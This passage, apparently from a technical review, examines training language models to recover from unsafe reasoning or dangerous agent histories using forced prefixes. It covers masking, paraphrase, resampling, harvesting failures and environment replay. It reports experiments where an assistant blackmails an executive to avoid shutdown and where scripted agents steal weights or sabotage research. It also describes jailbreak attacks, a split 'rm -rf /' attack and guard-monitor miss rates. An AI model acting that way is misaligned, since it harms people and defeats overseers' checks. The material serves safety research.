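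After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only about 2 of 1,033 harmful test prompts (0.2%) and gave unsafe answers to about 50 (4.8%). It was trained to reset using unsafe answers from a public dataset, but it almost never reset when it wrote unsafe text itself. A model that resets only after text it didn't write would behave this way, and so would one that had barely learned to reset at all. Only about a tenth of the training data concerned safety, so the second explanation is also possible.

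After the second stage, the model reset on 49.9% of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without resets. So training on other models' unsafe text carried over to the model's own answers. The training also made the model overcautious. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report that the model sometimes reset after text that was still safe.

Masking the prefix does not by itself produce robust recovery. Peng and colleagues applied backtracking to DSLlama-8B and inserted unsafe reasoning at test time. The model gave safe answers 67.51% of the time, less often than after reinforcement learning without prefixes and far less often than after RECAP.

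### What the mask leaves in place

The mask removes the reward for writing the forced text, but the continuation still depends on that text, including its style. Training also changes how the policy processes the prefix, because the loss on the continuation depends on the internal representations of the forced tokens, and the update adjusts the parameters that produced them. If a style unlike the policy's own helps predict which continuation will earn the reward, the policy can become better at detecting that style, even when every forced token is masked.

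The mask also does not correct for how improbable the prefix was. In the earlier example, the developer's dangerous turn had a log-probability of −205 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹. A full correction for off-policy text would multiply the continuation's update by that probability, and the episode would have practically no effect on training. Forced prefixes work only because trainers omit this correction. The drawback is that training improves the policy's behaviour after text it would almost never write, and its behaviour after its own text improves only to the extent that the improvement generalises.

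Improbable prefixes can also make training unstable. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, reused each batch of rollouts for 1,024 updates with very loose clipping, and training eventually collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring rollouts in which some token had become extremely improbable under the current policy. Masking the text after those tokens helped, but masking the tokens themselves did not. With an improbable forced prefix, the whole continuation comes after such tokens, and it stays in the loss because the usual mask covers only the prefix. The danger is smaller if the continuations are fresh, which is a reason not to reuse them for many updates.

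If the policy learns to imitate the forced text, that text soon becomes something it would write, so the style no longer marks it as inserted, but the policy has also learned to write the mistake. If the trainer masks the loss on the text, the policy does not learn the mistake, but the text stays recognisable as inserted for the whole run and can keep serving as a cue.

Huang and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average loss per token on R1's solutions, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. With Prefix-RFT, the loss ended at 0.45, although the method trained on only a fifth of the prefix tokens. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it rose from 0.67 to 0.81, so R1's text became less probable under the policy during training. That run used no prefixes, and a run with masked prefixes might differ. Still, a trainer who masks the loss on prefixes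 cannot assume that the policy will adapt to the developer's style.

The developer could partly address this by writing harmless turns in the same clipped sentences and training the policy to imitate them, then using masked prefixes for the dangerous episodes. This would make the style more familiar to the policy without rewarding it for endangering the backups. It would also change how the agent writes in deployment, and a dangerous turn might still stand out in ways that the harmless ones do not.

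Another option is to avoid prefixes the policy didn't write. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) trains models to recover from safety violations in their own live outputs, so the policy itself writes the text before the recovery. For a rare hazard, however, the trainer still has to get the policy to write the mistake.

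## Having the policy write the prefix itself

A developer who wants dangerous prefixes in the policy's own style can have the policy write them. But the policy rarely makes the mistake unless it is induced to, and most ways of inducing it leave traces in the text. The table orders the methods by how many of the developer's choices each one keeps, from most to none.

| Method | Main cost | What stays off-policy | How to check for the danger |
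|---|---|---|---|
| The policy paraphrases a handwritten prefix | One rewrite and one check per prefix | The developer's plan and the order of its steps | Compare the facts, conclusion and command with the original |
| The policy first reads examples of its own ordinary writing, then writes the prefix | The same, plus a few samples | A line of thought that someone else asked for | Have a separate model judge where the text is heading |
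| The policy writes under a steering instruction, which the trainer then removes | A few samples per prefix | Whatever else the instruction changed, such as how often the policy doubts itself | Look for traces of the instruction, and let the policy continue without it |
| The policy samples many turns in context, and the trainer keeps those with the mistake | Tens to thousands of samples per prefix | Only the selection | Have a second judge review some of the selected turns |
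| The trainer collects the policy's own failures | A monitor on every rollout and, for rare hazards, thousands of episodes per prefix | Nothing at first, but the text ages as the policy changes | Measure the monitor's errors on labelled examples |

### Paraphrase and imitation

In the backup example, a paraphrase by the policy removed 115 of the 142 nats that separated the developer's dangerous turn from an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues used rewriting for the opposite purpose, putting a model's text into another model's voice, but a trainer could give the policy much the same instructions. For inserted reasoning, their rewriter had to keep the arguments and direction of the text, stay within 20% of its length, and break off mid-sentence if the original did. It did not see the question that the text answered.

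Changing only the voice of a text, by having another model reword it, multiplied the odds that a model would classify the text as not its own by about 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. If a policy is sensitive to voice, like the Claude models, rewriting the prefix in the policy's own voice should make the prefix much harder for it to recognise as off-policy.

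A paraphrased prefix still follows the developer's plan. The policy might have opened the configuration file before listing any directories, or considered two options where the developer considered one. Rewording doesn't remove these differences, and the policy could learn to react to them instead of to the phrasing.

Showing the policy examples of its ordinary writing can bring the prefixes it writes closer to its usual style. Wang and colleagues showed each model five of its own unaltered answers before it wrote the text for insertion. The share of insertions that Opus 4.5 disowned then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for answer openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier replies. For Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for answer openings. Each model wrote its own insertions both with and without the examples, so the improvement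 came from the examples.

This also casts doubt on Opus's usual reason for disowning inserted reasoning, which was that the text began with a visible tag. Wang and colleagues mention no change in how they inserted the text. If the tag was there both times, the wording mattered more than Opus suggested.

The models' resistance also fell, but by less. The drop may have occurred because part of their tendency to return to their usual preference was a reaction to odd-sounding text, or because the examples led them to write more persuasive arguments. Most of the resistance remained, which is encouraging for recovery training because it suggests a policy can still object to the content of a prefix it takes for its own.

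The near-zero detection rates probably overstate how well the method works, because they were measured with the quick question. A trainer should repeat the test with the more effective question and add the likelihood and classifier checks. The examples can also introduce a new cue. Wang and colleagues used the same five for every text of a given type, and if a policy borrows phrases from them, those phrases will recur throughout the training set.

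### Checking that the danger survived

The policy may correct the mistake while rewriting the prefix, and better safety training probably makes this more likely. A corrected prefix can waste an episode and can also do harm. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on prefixes that already leaned towards refusal, it was far worse at resisting jailbreaks than a model trained without prefixes.

Wang and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read every inserted text with its question and two options, and identify which option the text favoured. They dropped the text if Haiku chose wrongly or could not tell. Where models had written reasoning against their own preferences, this check removed only one of Opus 4.5's 652 texts, but 17% of Gemma 3 27B's, 15% of DeepSeek V3's and 12% of Qwen3-coder's. When other models later reworded the surviving texts, the pass rate changed by only 0.2%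 on average. In this experiment, models were much more likely to lose the intended content when first writing a text than when rewording another model's.

A preference for indie games is easier to check than a hidden mistake. In the backup example, the judge has to know that the directory holds the only copies of the backups and notice if the new version mentions them, even in passing. It helps to give the judge the original and a short list of what must remain: the configuration file in the history, the description of the directory as clutter, and the decision to delete it. The judge should also reject any version that adds a doubt.

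The trainer can also compare how often the two versions lead to harm by having the policy continue from each before training. Suppose it deletes the directory in 35 of 50 continuations from the developer's text but in only 10 of 50 from the paraphrase. If the continuations from the paraphrase repeatedly refer to a caveat that the developer did not write, the paraphrase has softened the mistake. If deletions instead rose from 35 to 45, that would suggest that the developer's style was already making the policy more cautious.

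### Writing under an instruction that the trainer then removes

The trainer can use a steering instruction instead of writing a prefix by hand. The trainer tells the policy to act as an engineer in a hurry who never rereads a file, lets it work on the full server, cuts the episode before the deletion, and removes the instruction from the context. The policy then has chosen both the plan and the wording of the prefix.

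Wang and colleagues' standard insertions were of this kind, so the detection rates for those insertions without examples are a rough guide to how recognisable such text is.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a similar case, in which they removed a hint after it had influenced a model's reasoning. They gave DSQwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they hand-picked a piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed this reasoning after the same question without the hint, cutting it off after each sentence in turn, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut.

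The more of the hinted reasoning the model had in its context, the more often it gave the suggested answer. The rise was usually gradual, and the model did not immediately backtrack. So text written under an influence can still mislead a model after the influence is removed, and a trainer needs a dangerous prefix to have this effect. But Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that did not mention the hint, and a trainer would likewise have to discard prefixes that refer to the instruction.

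Subtler traces of the instruction are harder to filter out. Across all the reasoning that Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A policy told to be careless will probably also reconsider less often. This is partly a feature of the dangerous behavior itself, because an agent that stops to reconsider is less likely to make the mistake. But the instructed prefixes may all show less doubt than the policy's natural mistakes do.

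### Resampling in context

Instead of using an instruction, the trainer can sample many versions of the next turn from the policy and keep one that contains the mistake. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took reasoning that led to blackmail and tried to deter the blackmail by inserting a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. They did the same in a scenario where the model exposes private information as a whistleblower.

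The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' reasoning, taken from the same model's reasoning in another run, or resampled from the model at the point of insertion. For the resampled sentences, the researchers used a measure of semantic similarity to keep candidates with the intended meaning. The first three kinds changed the rate of blackmail very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets.

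Macar and colleagues also looked at the reasoning immediately around each insertion. The figures are percentages of insertions. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
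| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| From the same model in another run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Resampled in context | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences from another run did no better than handwritten ones. It was therefore not enough for the model to have written the sentence, which also had to fit what came before it. For example, one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the speculation in the previous line. The experiment is less informative about style, because many of the inserted sentences, such as "But I'm not sure", were too short and generic to have much of a style.

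The local differences are also much smaller than the differences in the final decision. Handwritten sentences often changed the next few lines, but the model must usually have returned to blackmail afterward.

High likelihood did not make up for poor fit when Macar and colleagues let an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities construct the insertions. These still had less effect than resampled ones. In mathematics, however, handwritten sentences failed to have a local effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones. Resampling may therefore have an advantage only for decisions that depend heavily on context, but the decision in the backup example is one of these.

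These insertions pushed the model away from harm, whereas a forced prefix pushes it towards harm. If the same thing happens in that direction, a mistake that does not fit its context may never influence what the model does next. The agent might ignore the sentence that calls the directory clutter, carry on with its earlier plan and collect the reward without recognising any danger. RECAP's tests on untrained models showed that long passages at the very start of a model's reasoning are an exception.

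There is also a mathematical reason to prefer resampling. Let P be the probability that the policy, left to itself, writes a passage x containing the mistake. Suppose some other procedure always produces such passages, and gives each one the probability q(x). Then the average over its passages of

log q(x) − log π(x)

is at least −log P, where π(x) is the passage's probability under the policy. If P is one in 20,000, the minimum is 9.9 nats, however long the passage. Sampling from the policy and keeping every passage with the mistake reaches this minimum exactly, because it makes each of them 1/P times as probable and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The rarity of the mistake accounts for the whole 9.9 nats. A steering instruction generally costs more, and the trainer can measure how much by scoring each passage with the instruction in the context and again without it.

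The judge that selects the passages can reintroduce a style difference between the prefixes and the policy's usual outputs. If it detects the mistake only when the policy uses the word "clutter", every prefix will contain that word.

The drawback is the number of samples, and Macar and colleagues name the amount of compute as the main limitation of their approach. The trainer needs far fewer samples if the mistake builds up in stages. Suppose the agent endangers the backups only if it fails to connect the configuration file with the directory, then decides that the directory is temporary, and then plans to delete it without asking. If each of these happens once in 27 attempts given the one before, all three happen about once in 20,000 attempts. A trainer who resamples each turn until it goes wrong needs about 27 attempts per turn, or 81 in total, because the attempts add up instead of multiplying.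 This is the best case; if a single turn accounts for all the rarity, the trainer needs about 20,000 samples of that turn, though not 20,000 complete episodes.

Where even that takes too many resources, the trainer can insert only the decisive sentence and let the policy write everything around it. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao et al., 2026) uses short insertions of this kind to correct mistakes. In its maths experiments, the policy writes up to 512 tokens at a time. A judge reviews them, cuts the text at the first faulty step and adds a correction of at most 64 tokens, after which the policy continues. The judge can intervene up to four times per rollout. It may be a stronger model, or the policy itself with access to information it normally lacks.

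The method beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.44 percentage points in maths and programming. It still worked when the policy supplied its own corrections, and a moderate amount of intervention gave the best results. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests why more intervention is not better. If the policy gives every inserted token a probability of at least ν, its own probability for the whole rollout is at least νᴺ times the probability under the method, where N is the number of inserted tokens, so the guarantee weakens with each one. The same bound applies when the inserted tokens contain a mistake, but Chen and colleagues also train on the inserted tokens, whereas anyone training a model to recover from mistakes should mask them.

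### Harvesting the policy's own failures

If the policy fails often enough, the trainer can wait for its mistakes and reuse them, as Zhang and colleagues do in Self-ReSET (May 2026).

In each update, the policy produces 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token of the reasoning as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on the text up to that point. If two tokens in a row are labeled controversial or unsafe, the reasoning counts as a failure. The software cuts it at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt and the prefix in a first-in-first-out buffer of 256 items.

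Later updates start from prefixes in the buffer and return to ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty. The policy continues from the stored prefix, and a second guard model scores the final answer. A safe answer gets a reward of 1, but if the request is harmless, the answer must also not be a refusal. The loss covers only the newly generated tokens. Rollouts that began from a stored prefix never add prefixes to the buffer, so errors can't build on one another.

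Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. A typical run took about 150 hours of computing time on H100 processors. They compared Self-ReSET with DAPO without prefixes and with their own rerun of RECAP, whose code was not yet public. The first test below uses a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts with no inserted text. In the second, the model must continue from the first 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning by the same model. The scores are percentages of safe answers.

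| Policy | Test | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP rerun | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B | WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DSQwen-7B | Own unsafe prefix | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| DSLlama-8B | WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| DSLlama-8B | Own unsafe prefix | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Own unsafe prefix | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

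Self-ReSET did best in every row. The trained models still answered 96% to 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so this result did not come from refusing everything. LlamaGuard-3, which was not used in training, judged safety.

The second test uses unsafe reasoning in the model's own style, so it comes closer than any of RECAP's own tests to what someone training a model to recover wants to know. However, the trained models were probably recovering from text written by an earlier version of themselves. All of Qwen3-8B's scores on this test, at every prefix length and after every kind of training, are whole multiples of 1/106, so all four versions of the model seem to have continued the same 106 pieces of reasoning. The untrained model failed on 44% of the 250 WildJailbreak prompts, or about 110, so these were probably its failures. Of the 106 cases, the model recovered in 88 after Self-ReSET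 training, 46 after DAPO and 43 after RECAP, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

Practice on a model's own mistakes also helped with text it had not written. Zhang and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek models on attacks that were built from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and disguise the harmful purpose in small steps. DSQwen-7B resisted 23.5% of the attacks after Self-ReSET and 2.0% after RECAP, and DSLlama-8B resisted 37% and 10.5%, so most attacks still succeeded after either method.

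The method depends on how accurately its monitor detects unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues checked the guard model against GPT-4o's judgements on 2,935 partial pieces of reasoning, and report that 94.2% of those it flagged were unsafe. About 88% of the whole sample was unsafe, however, so flagging at random would have scored about 88%. Their error counts imply that the guard missed roughly 35% of the unsafe prefixes and flagged roughly 30% of the safe ones. Mistakes that the guard misses never enter the buffer, so the policy gets no practice in recovering from them. A guard trained to spot harmful content would probably miss the backup example, because a plan to delete a directory looks harmless unless it is read together with the configuration file.

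The rarity of some hazards is an even bigger obstacle. If a hazard occurs once in 20,000 episodes, filling the buffer once would take about five million episodes. Harvesting therefore suits failures the policy still commits regularly, and for a rare hazard the trainer would have to resample first.

### How much of Self-ReSET's lead is due to style

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to training on the policy's own current failures. But Self-ReSET and the RECAP rerun differ in several ways besides the voice of the prefix:

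- Self-ReSET cuts each prefix at the first unsafe token, whereas RECAP's prefixes run to 500 words wherever the danger begins;
- the buffer keeps up with the policy's changing mistakes, but the rerun's prefixes stay fixed throughout training;
- every prefix in the buffer has failed the guard's check. Peng and colleagues also filtered theirs, but the description of the rerun mentions no such step. Since the untrained DSQwen-7B gave safe answers to 40% of StrongREJECT requests, an unfiltered set could contain many prefixes that already lead to a safe answer;
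- Self-ReSET returns to the prompts on which the policy has just gone wrong. This could help even without the prefixes;
- Self-ReSET made three passes through the prompts and the baselines made six, although its replayed prefixes may have made up the difference.

The rerun provides a partial test of whether style explains the gap between RECAP and Self-ReSET. Its prefixes for harmful prompts came from DSQwen-7B, which was also one of the three policies, so they matched that policy's own style, at least when training began. On WildJailbreak, RECAP trailed Self-ReSET by 16.4 points with DSQwen-7B, compared with 1.6 with DSLlama-8B and 14.9 with Qwen3-8B. If unfamiliar style were the cause, the gap should have been smallest with DSQwen-7B. Nearly all of the 16.4 points must have some other cause, such as the cut, the filter or the age of the prefixes.

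The gap on DSLlama-8B is small partly because even DAPO reached 87.8 there, which left little room for improvement. The test with unsafe prefixes leaves more room, and the gaps were 25.2 points for DSQwen-7B, 19.5 for DSLlama-8B and 42.4 for Qwen3-8B. Compared with DAPO, the rerun's prefixes improved recovery by 6.8 points in the model that had written them and by 23.5 points in DSLlama-8B, whereas an explanation based only on style would predict a larger gain in the model that had written them.

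Qwen3-8B fits that account better. Unlike the other two policies and the model that wrote the prefixes, it did not learn to reason from DeepSeek-R1. It had the widest gap in recovery, and RECAP gave it no benefit over DAPO on either test.

Yet Peng and colleagues found a clear benefit in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model of the same generation. Its WildJailbreak score rose from 80.72 to 90.65 with prefixes from DSQwen-7B, and to 89.88 with prefixes from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from a different family. So a Qwen3 model can learn from prefixes written by other models, and the choice between these two quite different models made almost no difference. The rerun's failure on Qwen3-8B may then have more to do with how Zhang and colleagues built the prefixes than with which model's style they were in.

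Peng and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3-4B could recover from its own unsafe reasoning, though, which is where a style trigger would cause harm. The only figures for a policy whose reasoning came from a different source than the prefixes are Qwen3-8B's 40.6% after RECAP and 43.4% after DAPO. Those figures could come from a policy that had learned to recover only from text from another source, or from one whose training prefixes were often not dangerous.

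## Prefixes made of tool calls and past agent steps

When a forced prefix includes tool calls, the computer the agent works on has to be in the state those calls would have left it in. Any mismatch between the history and the computer's state is a cue that the prefix is artificial, and rewriting the prefix in the policy's own style does not remove that cue.

Suppose the developer in the backup example types the whole history by hand, including the tool outputs, and then starts the agent on an ordinary test server. In the history, a configuration file sends the nightly backups to the directory that the agent is about to delete, but on the server the same file has its default contents. An agent that deletes the directory without checking never notices the mismatch. If the agent rereads the file, as the developer wants, it finds no mention of backups and may reasonably conclude that the deletion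 is safe. It then deletes the directory and loses the reward because it checked. Over many such episodes, the policy can learn to abandon the deletion without checking anything.

The history can also disagree with the live environment in smaller ways. It may show a disk that is 97% full when the live disk is nearly empty, or an edit to a file that is actually unchanged. If such a mismatch recurs across the forced episodes, the policy can learn to treat it as the signal to recover.

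### Making the history agree with the computer

The remedy is to actually run the forced commands. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model for agent work, lists three ways to recover the state at the splice point. The training software can restore a snapshot, rebuild the starting environment and repeat the actions, or reconnect to a saved session. It then compares a fingerprint of the recovered state with the recorded fingerprint, and rejects the episode if they differ or if something the episode depends on is missing.

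*From Trajectories to Prefixes* compares the tool outputs instead. In a text-based crafting game, the software replays the teacher's actions from the start and keeps the prefix only if the structured parts of the new observations match the recorded ones. It discards mismatched prefixes without trying to repair them.

Repeating commands is simple, but small failures add up. If each command reproduces its recorded result 98% of the time, a 20-step prefix is reproduced correctly in 67% of attempts. With a separate replay for each of eight continuations, only about 4% of groups would have eight correct replays. In the other groups, the continuations would not all start from the same situation. Restoring one snapshot eight times avoids this problem. Discarding mismatched replays removes episodes that depend on the clock, the network or other users, and some hazards arise only in those episodes.

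Even when a replay succeeds, the agent's saved reasoning may not match the new outputs. If the agent wrote that a directory takes up 412 GB and the repeated command reports 409 GB, the agent appears to have misread the output. The trainer can keep the recorded output, if it also matches the state of the live server, or have the policy rewrite the agent's sentence.

### Replaying the policy's own steps

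Zhu and colleagues used replay to keep coding tasks at a useful difficulty. In their method, Prefix Sampling, the policy first attempts each task eight times. If one or two attempts succeed, the trainer saves a successful one and starts later rollouts from its opening. If six or seven succeed, the trainer does the same with a failed attempt, which trains the policy to recover from its own mistakes.

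The software runs the saved responses through the same parser and executor as live ones. The current policy then continues, with the loss on the replayed tokens masked.

The prefix initially covers half of the saved attempt's steps. The software then lengthens or shortens it by five percentage points at a time to keep the success rate near 50%. The table compares Prefix Sampling with ordinary training on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues.

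| | 14B, ordinary | 14B, Prefix Sampling | 32B, ordinary | 32B, Prefix Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score (% solved) | 27.4 | 29.5 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Updates to reach the ordinary run's best level | 300 | 170 | 410 | 290 |
| Hours to reach that level | 133.1 | 66.3 | 268.0 | 172.9 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, "reach" means coming within the variation between repeated evaluations. The main gain is therefore speed. Some of the speedup comes from not generating the replayed steps again, which cut the smaller model's average time per update from 1,597 to 1,405 seconds. Each score is an average of eight evaluations of one checkpoint, so the scores do not measure variation between training runs.

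Zhu and colleagues ran their ablations only on mathematics problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training took 211 updates to converge, and the full method took 110. Without the failed openings, the method took 186, so most of the speedup depended on them, although removing them also left fewer groups with mixed results. The failed openings misled the policy. On problems it had solved in seven of eight attempts, it succeeded in only about 52% of continuations from a failed opening.

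None of the ablations removes the mask. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* comes closer to testing the mask's effect on agents. It reports results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on prefixes from a stronger model's successful attempts. In the crafting game, the model succeeded 66.3% of the time when the prefix was masked, so that the loss covered only the continuation, and 81.6% when the loss also covered the prefix. Ordinary reinforcement learning without prefixes reached 64.9%. In a grid-world game, success rates were 92.9% with masked prefixes, 94.3% with unmasked prefixes and 93.5% without prefixes. As in Huang and colleagues' maths experiments, masked prefixes brought little or no gain, and the improvement came from imitating good prefixes.

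The same loss would be harmful in recovery training. It applies the absolute value of the continuation's average advantage to the prefix tokens, so training makes the prefix more probable whether the continuation succeeds or fails.

In Prefix Sampling, the policy wrote the prefixes itself during the same run, so the method does not test the effect of a style unlike the policy's own. It also cannot supply rare hazards, since it saves failures only from tasks where the policy fails once or twice in eight attempts. Its rule for prefix length does not depend on when the harm occurs. If the agent deleted the backups at step 12 of a 20-step attempt, a prefix covering 70% of the steps would include the deletion and leave nothing to recover.

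### What models notice in an agent's history

A faithful replay removes contradictions between the history and the computer, but a model may still recognise the history as inserted. Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 transcripts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and Claude Sonnet 4 checked for realism. The transcripts showed agents doing things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research. For each transcript, they picked a random message showing misconduct from the later part, cut the transcript before it, and had the tested model continue. They then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

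There is no false-positive rate to compare with this figure, because it is hard to get a model to produce such misconduct by itself. The comparison matters because a model can deny authorship at a high rate without distinguishing its own work from anyone else's. On the paper's coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, even about most of its own successful work.

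The closest thing to a control is a set of episodes based on harmless versions of the same scenarios. On these, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 50%, or chance level, with a similarly worded question and 73% when the question described the signs of an insertion. The comparison is loose because several models produced the harmless episodes by working through them, while a single model scripted the misconduct. Still, it suggests that much of the 88% was a reaction to the misconduct or to the scripted writing, or a general tendency to answer no.

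The continuations are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Wang and colleagues point out that newer models may be better at returning to good behaviour, but may also be better at detecting an inserted history or a test. Opus 4.5 openly described the earlier actions as wrong in about 48% of cases, but most models did so in under 10%.

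Kirk, Souly and colleagues later developed a similar evaluation for *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026), according to Wang and colleagues, who include both Kirk and Souly. A model's refusal to continue an inserted history of sabotage is ambiguous in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also had six models attempt 50 ordinary coding tasks from SWE-bench, then had each model judge whether it had written a given attempt. Some, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote "I remember the whole thinking process". A dangerous prefix shows an agent in the middle of a failure, so these models may deny having written it for that reason, even if it matches their own style.

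The wording of the question mattered as much here as in the tests on everyday preferences. Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on the coding attempts with one version of the question and 54% with a version that did not mention insertion.

The hidden tags in these tests came from ordinary software processing. The testing software, Inspect, stored an identifier with each reply GPT-5.2 sent through one of OpenAI's interfaces. After Inspect saved and reloaded the message history, one route for sending it to another model turned each identifier into a string of characters at the end of its message.

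The attribution rate that Wang and colleagues report for Opus 4.5 was 24 percentage points higher on chat transcripts when the tags were present. On coding attempts it was 8.5 points lower, but this was a difference of only four attempts out of 47. If such software had prepared a training set, every forced turn could have carried a label invisible to anyone reading the transcripts.

### The prefix trap

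A trainer who wants natural histories could always use ones the policy generated, but research on distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher, shows a drawback. In on-policy distillation, the student works through a task and the teacher gives next-token probabilities at each point the student reaches. This is resource-intensive for agents because the tools have to run throughout training.

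*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the student's histories with recorded ones from the teacher. The student reads a recorded history and writes only the next action, which the teacher scores token by token. The action never runs, so training needs no tool calls.

This brings back covariate shift, because the student's own mistakes may lead it to situations that the teacher never reached. But if it practises on its own histories, the teacher has to advise in situations it would rarely have got into, where its advice may be poor. Liao and colleagues call this the prefix trap. They show that two terms limit how far the training objective can be from the ideal one. If the loss against an ideal target never exceeds B in size, the gap at a given turn is at most

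2B · TV(d, ρ) + E[ε].

Here d is the distribution of histories the student would reach, and ρ is the distribution used in training. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The last term is the average error, over the training histories, from using the teacher's answer instead of the ideal one. Moving ρ towards the student's histories reduces the first term but can increase the second.

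ReOPD uses teacher histories and samples early turns more often than late ones, because the student's and teacher's histories drift apart as errors accumulate. It was at least four times faster per rollout than on-policy distillation. On mathematics tasks with a code tool, it was also more accurate when the teacher was much stronger than the student. On search tasks, where the teacher was already reliable on the student's histories, the two methods performed about equally. A follow-up, *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), collects histories from fixed snapshots of a policy and uses reliability estimates to select which ones to train on.

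Recovery training can go wrong when a stronger model supplies the safe action. If that model takes over after the agent has described a backup directory as clutter, it may accept the claim, because it would not have made the mistake itself and may have little practice correcting it. Training on rewards removes the need for the stronger model's answer, but the judge that assigns the rewards must then be reliable on the same unusual histories.

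ReOPD's emphasis on early turns is also a poor fit for rare hazards. The agent announces the deletion late in the episode, after it has listed the directories and read the configuration file, so a schedule that favours early turns would train it least on that decisive turn.

### Training safe actions on the agent's own histories

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (August 2026) has the agent produce its own dangerous histories and still obtains reliable safe actions for them. It addresses users who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. For example, a user asks for one function that returns `rm -rf` and another that returns `/`, then asks the agent to run the two results together.

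The researchers ran the untrained agent on such requests and recorded the history just after the user's last message. They obtained 78 histories from 55 file-management tasks and discarded two in which the harm had already happened. They then showed the same model each harmful task in a single plain request, where the danger was easier to see, and sampled eight responses per task. Automatic checks left 52 of the 440 responses as examples of safe stopping. The researchers matched these to the histories and left out cases that the agent already handled safely, which produced 36 training examples. They added 20 examples of harmless work to discourage unnecessary changes in behaviour.

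The method, ReDiR, leaves the agent's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Before each action, the add-on reads the history and adds eight vectors to the agent's input. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two columns cover only tools absent from the add-on's training data.

| Model | All tasks, without ReDiR | All tasks, with ReDiR | New tools, without ReDiR | New tools, with ReDiR |
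|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8 | 7.9 | 63.4 | 6.8 |

The protected agent never refused unnecessarily in a test on 50 harmless tasks. The gain was smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, where the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 20.7% to 13.1%.

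The agent generated its own turns in every training history, so the add-on cannot have learned to stop in response to another model's style. It might have learned another regularity, such as the usual length of an attack. In one test, the researchers inserted up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one, and the success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10%, which makes it less likely that the add-on relies on a simple cue of that kind.

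Another experiment varied which model wrote the safe responses. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on its own responses, none of 30 attacks succeeded. One succeeded with responses from a larger model in the same family, four with responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and eleven with responses from Kimi-K2.5. A difference of one attack means little, but a difference of eleven is too large to attribute to chance. The histories were the same throughout, so the results support training on safe responses written by the policy itself. They do not show what would happen if another model had written the dangerous history. The effect may also be stronger here than in ordinary training, because a small add-on has limited ability to make a frozen model write in an unfamiliar style.

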